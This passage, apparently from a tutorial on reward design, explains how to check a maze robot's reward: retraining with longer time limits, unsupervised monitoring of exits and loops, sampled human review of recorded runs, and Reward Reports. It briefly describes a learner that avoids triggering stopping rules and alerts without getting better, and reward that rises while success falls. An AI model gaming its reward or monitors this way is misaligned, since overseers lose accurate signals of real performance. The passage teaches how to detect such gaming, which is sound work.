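Running the trained robot with a longer time limit shows whether it was slow or stuck when time ran out. Training again with a longer limit tests the reward, because the original limit may have been the only thing that made leaving worthwhile, as it was in the undiscounted maze with a 60-step limit. The designer can also check this by calculation, without training anything.

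### Checks that work without supervision

The loop sums, the rankings and the exact solution don't require the agent, so the designer can finish them before the agent starts work. The designer has to repeat them if someone changes the reward, γ or the time limit and retrains the agent. The designer also has to test removing terms one at a time before the agent starts work, because each version of the reward requires a separate training run.

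Once the robot is working alone, a program can still record exits, wall contacts and the time since the robot last entered a new square. It can stop the robot after, say, five visits to the same square in one run. If the robot keeps learning, the program can also alert someone when reward rises while the share of successful runs falls. The stopping rule and the alert should not be part of the reward, or the robot may learn to avoid triggering them without getting better at reaching the exit.

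Such a program can only detect problems in what it measures. A person can look for other problems by watching recorded runs, but probably only a sample of them. Having an AI model review the videos saves time but introduces new errors. In the experiments for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people discovered the problem only when they looked at the clips.

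Someone also has to decide in advance what should lead to a change. For this purpose, Gilbert and colleagues propose a "Reward Report", a document that records what the designers chose to reward and measure, why they chose it, and when they must update the document after the system is in use. For the maze robot, the report might require a new round of checks whenever fewer than 95% of a week's runs reach the exit.
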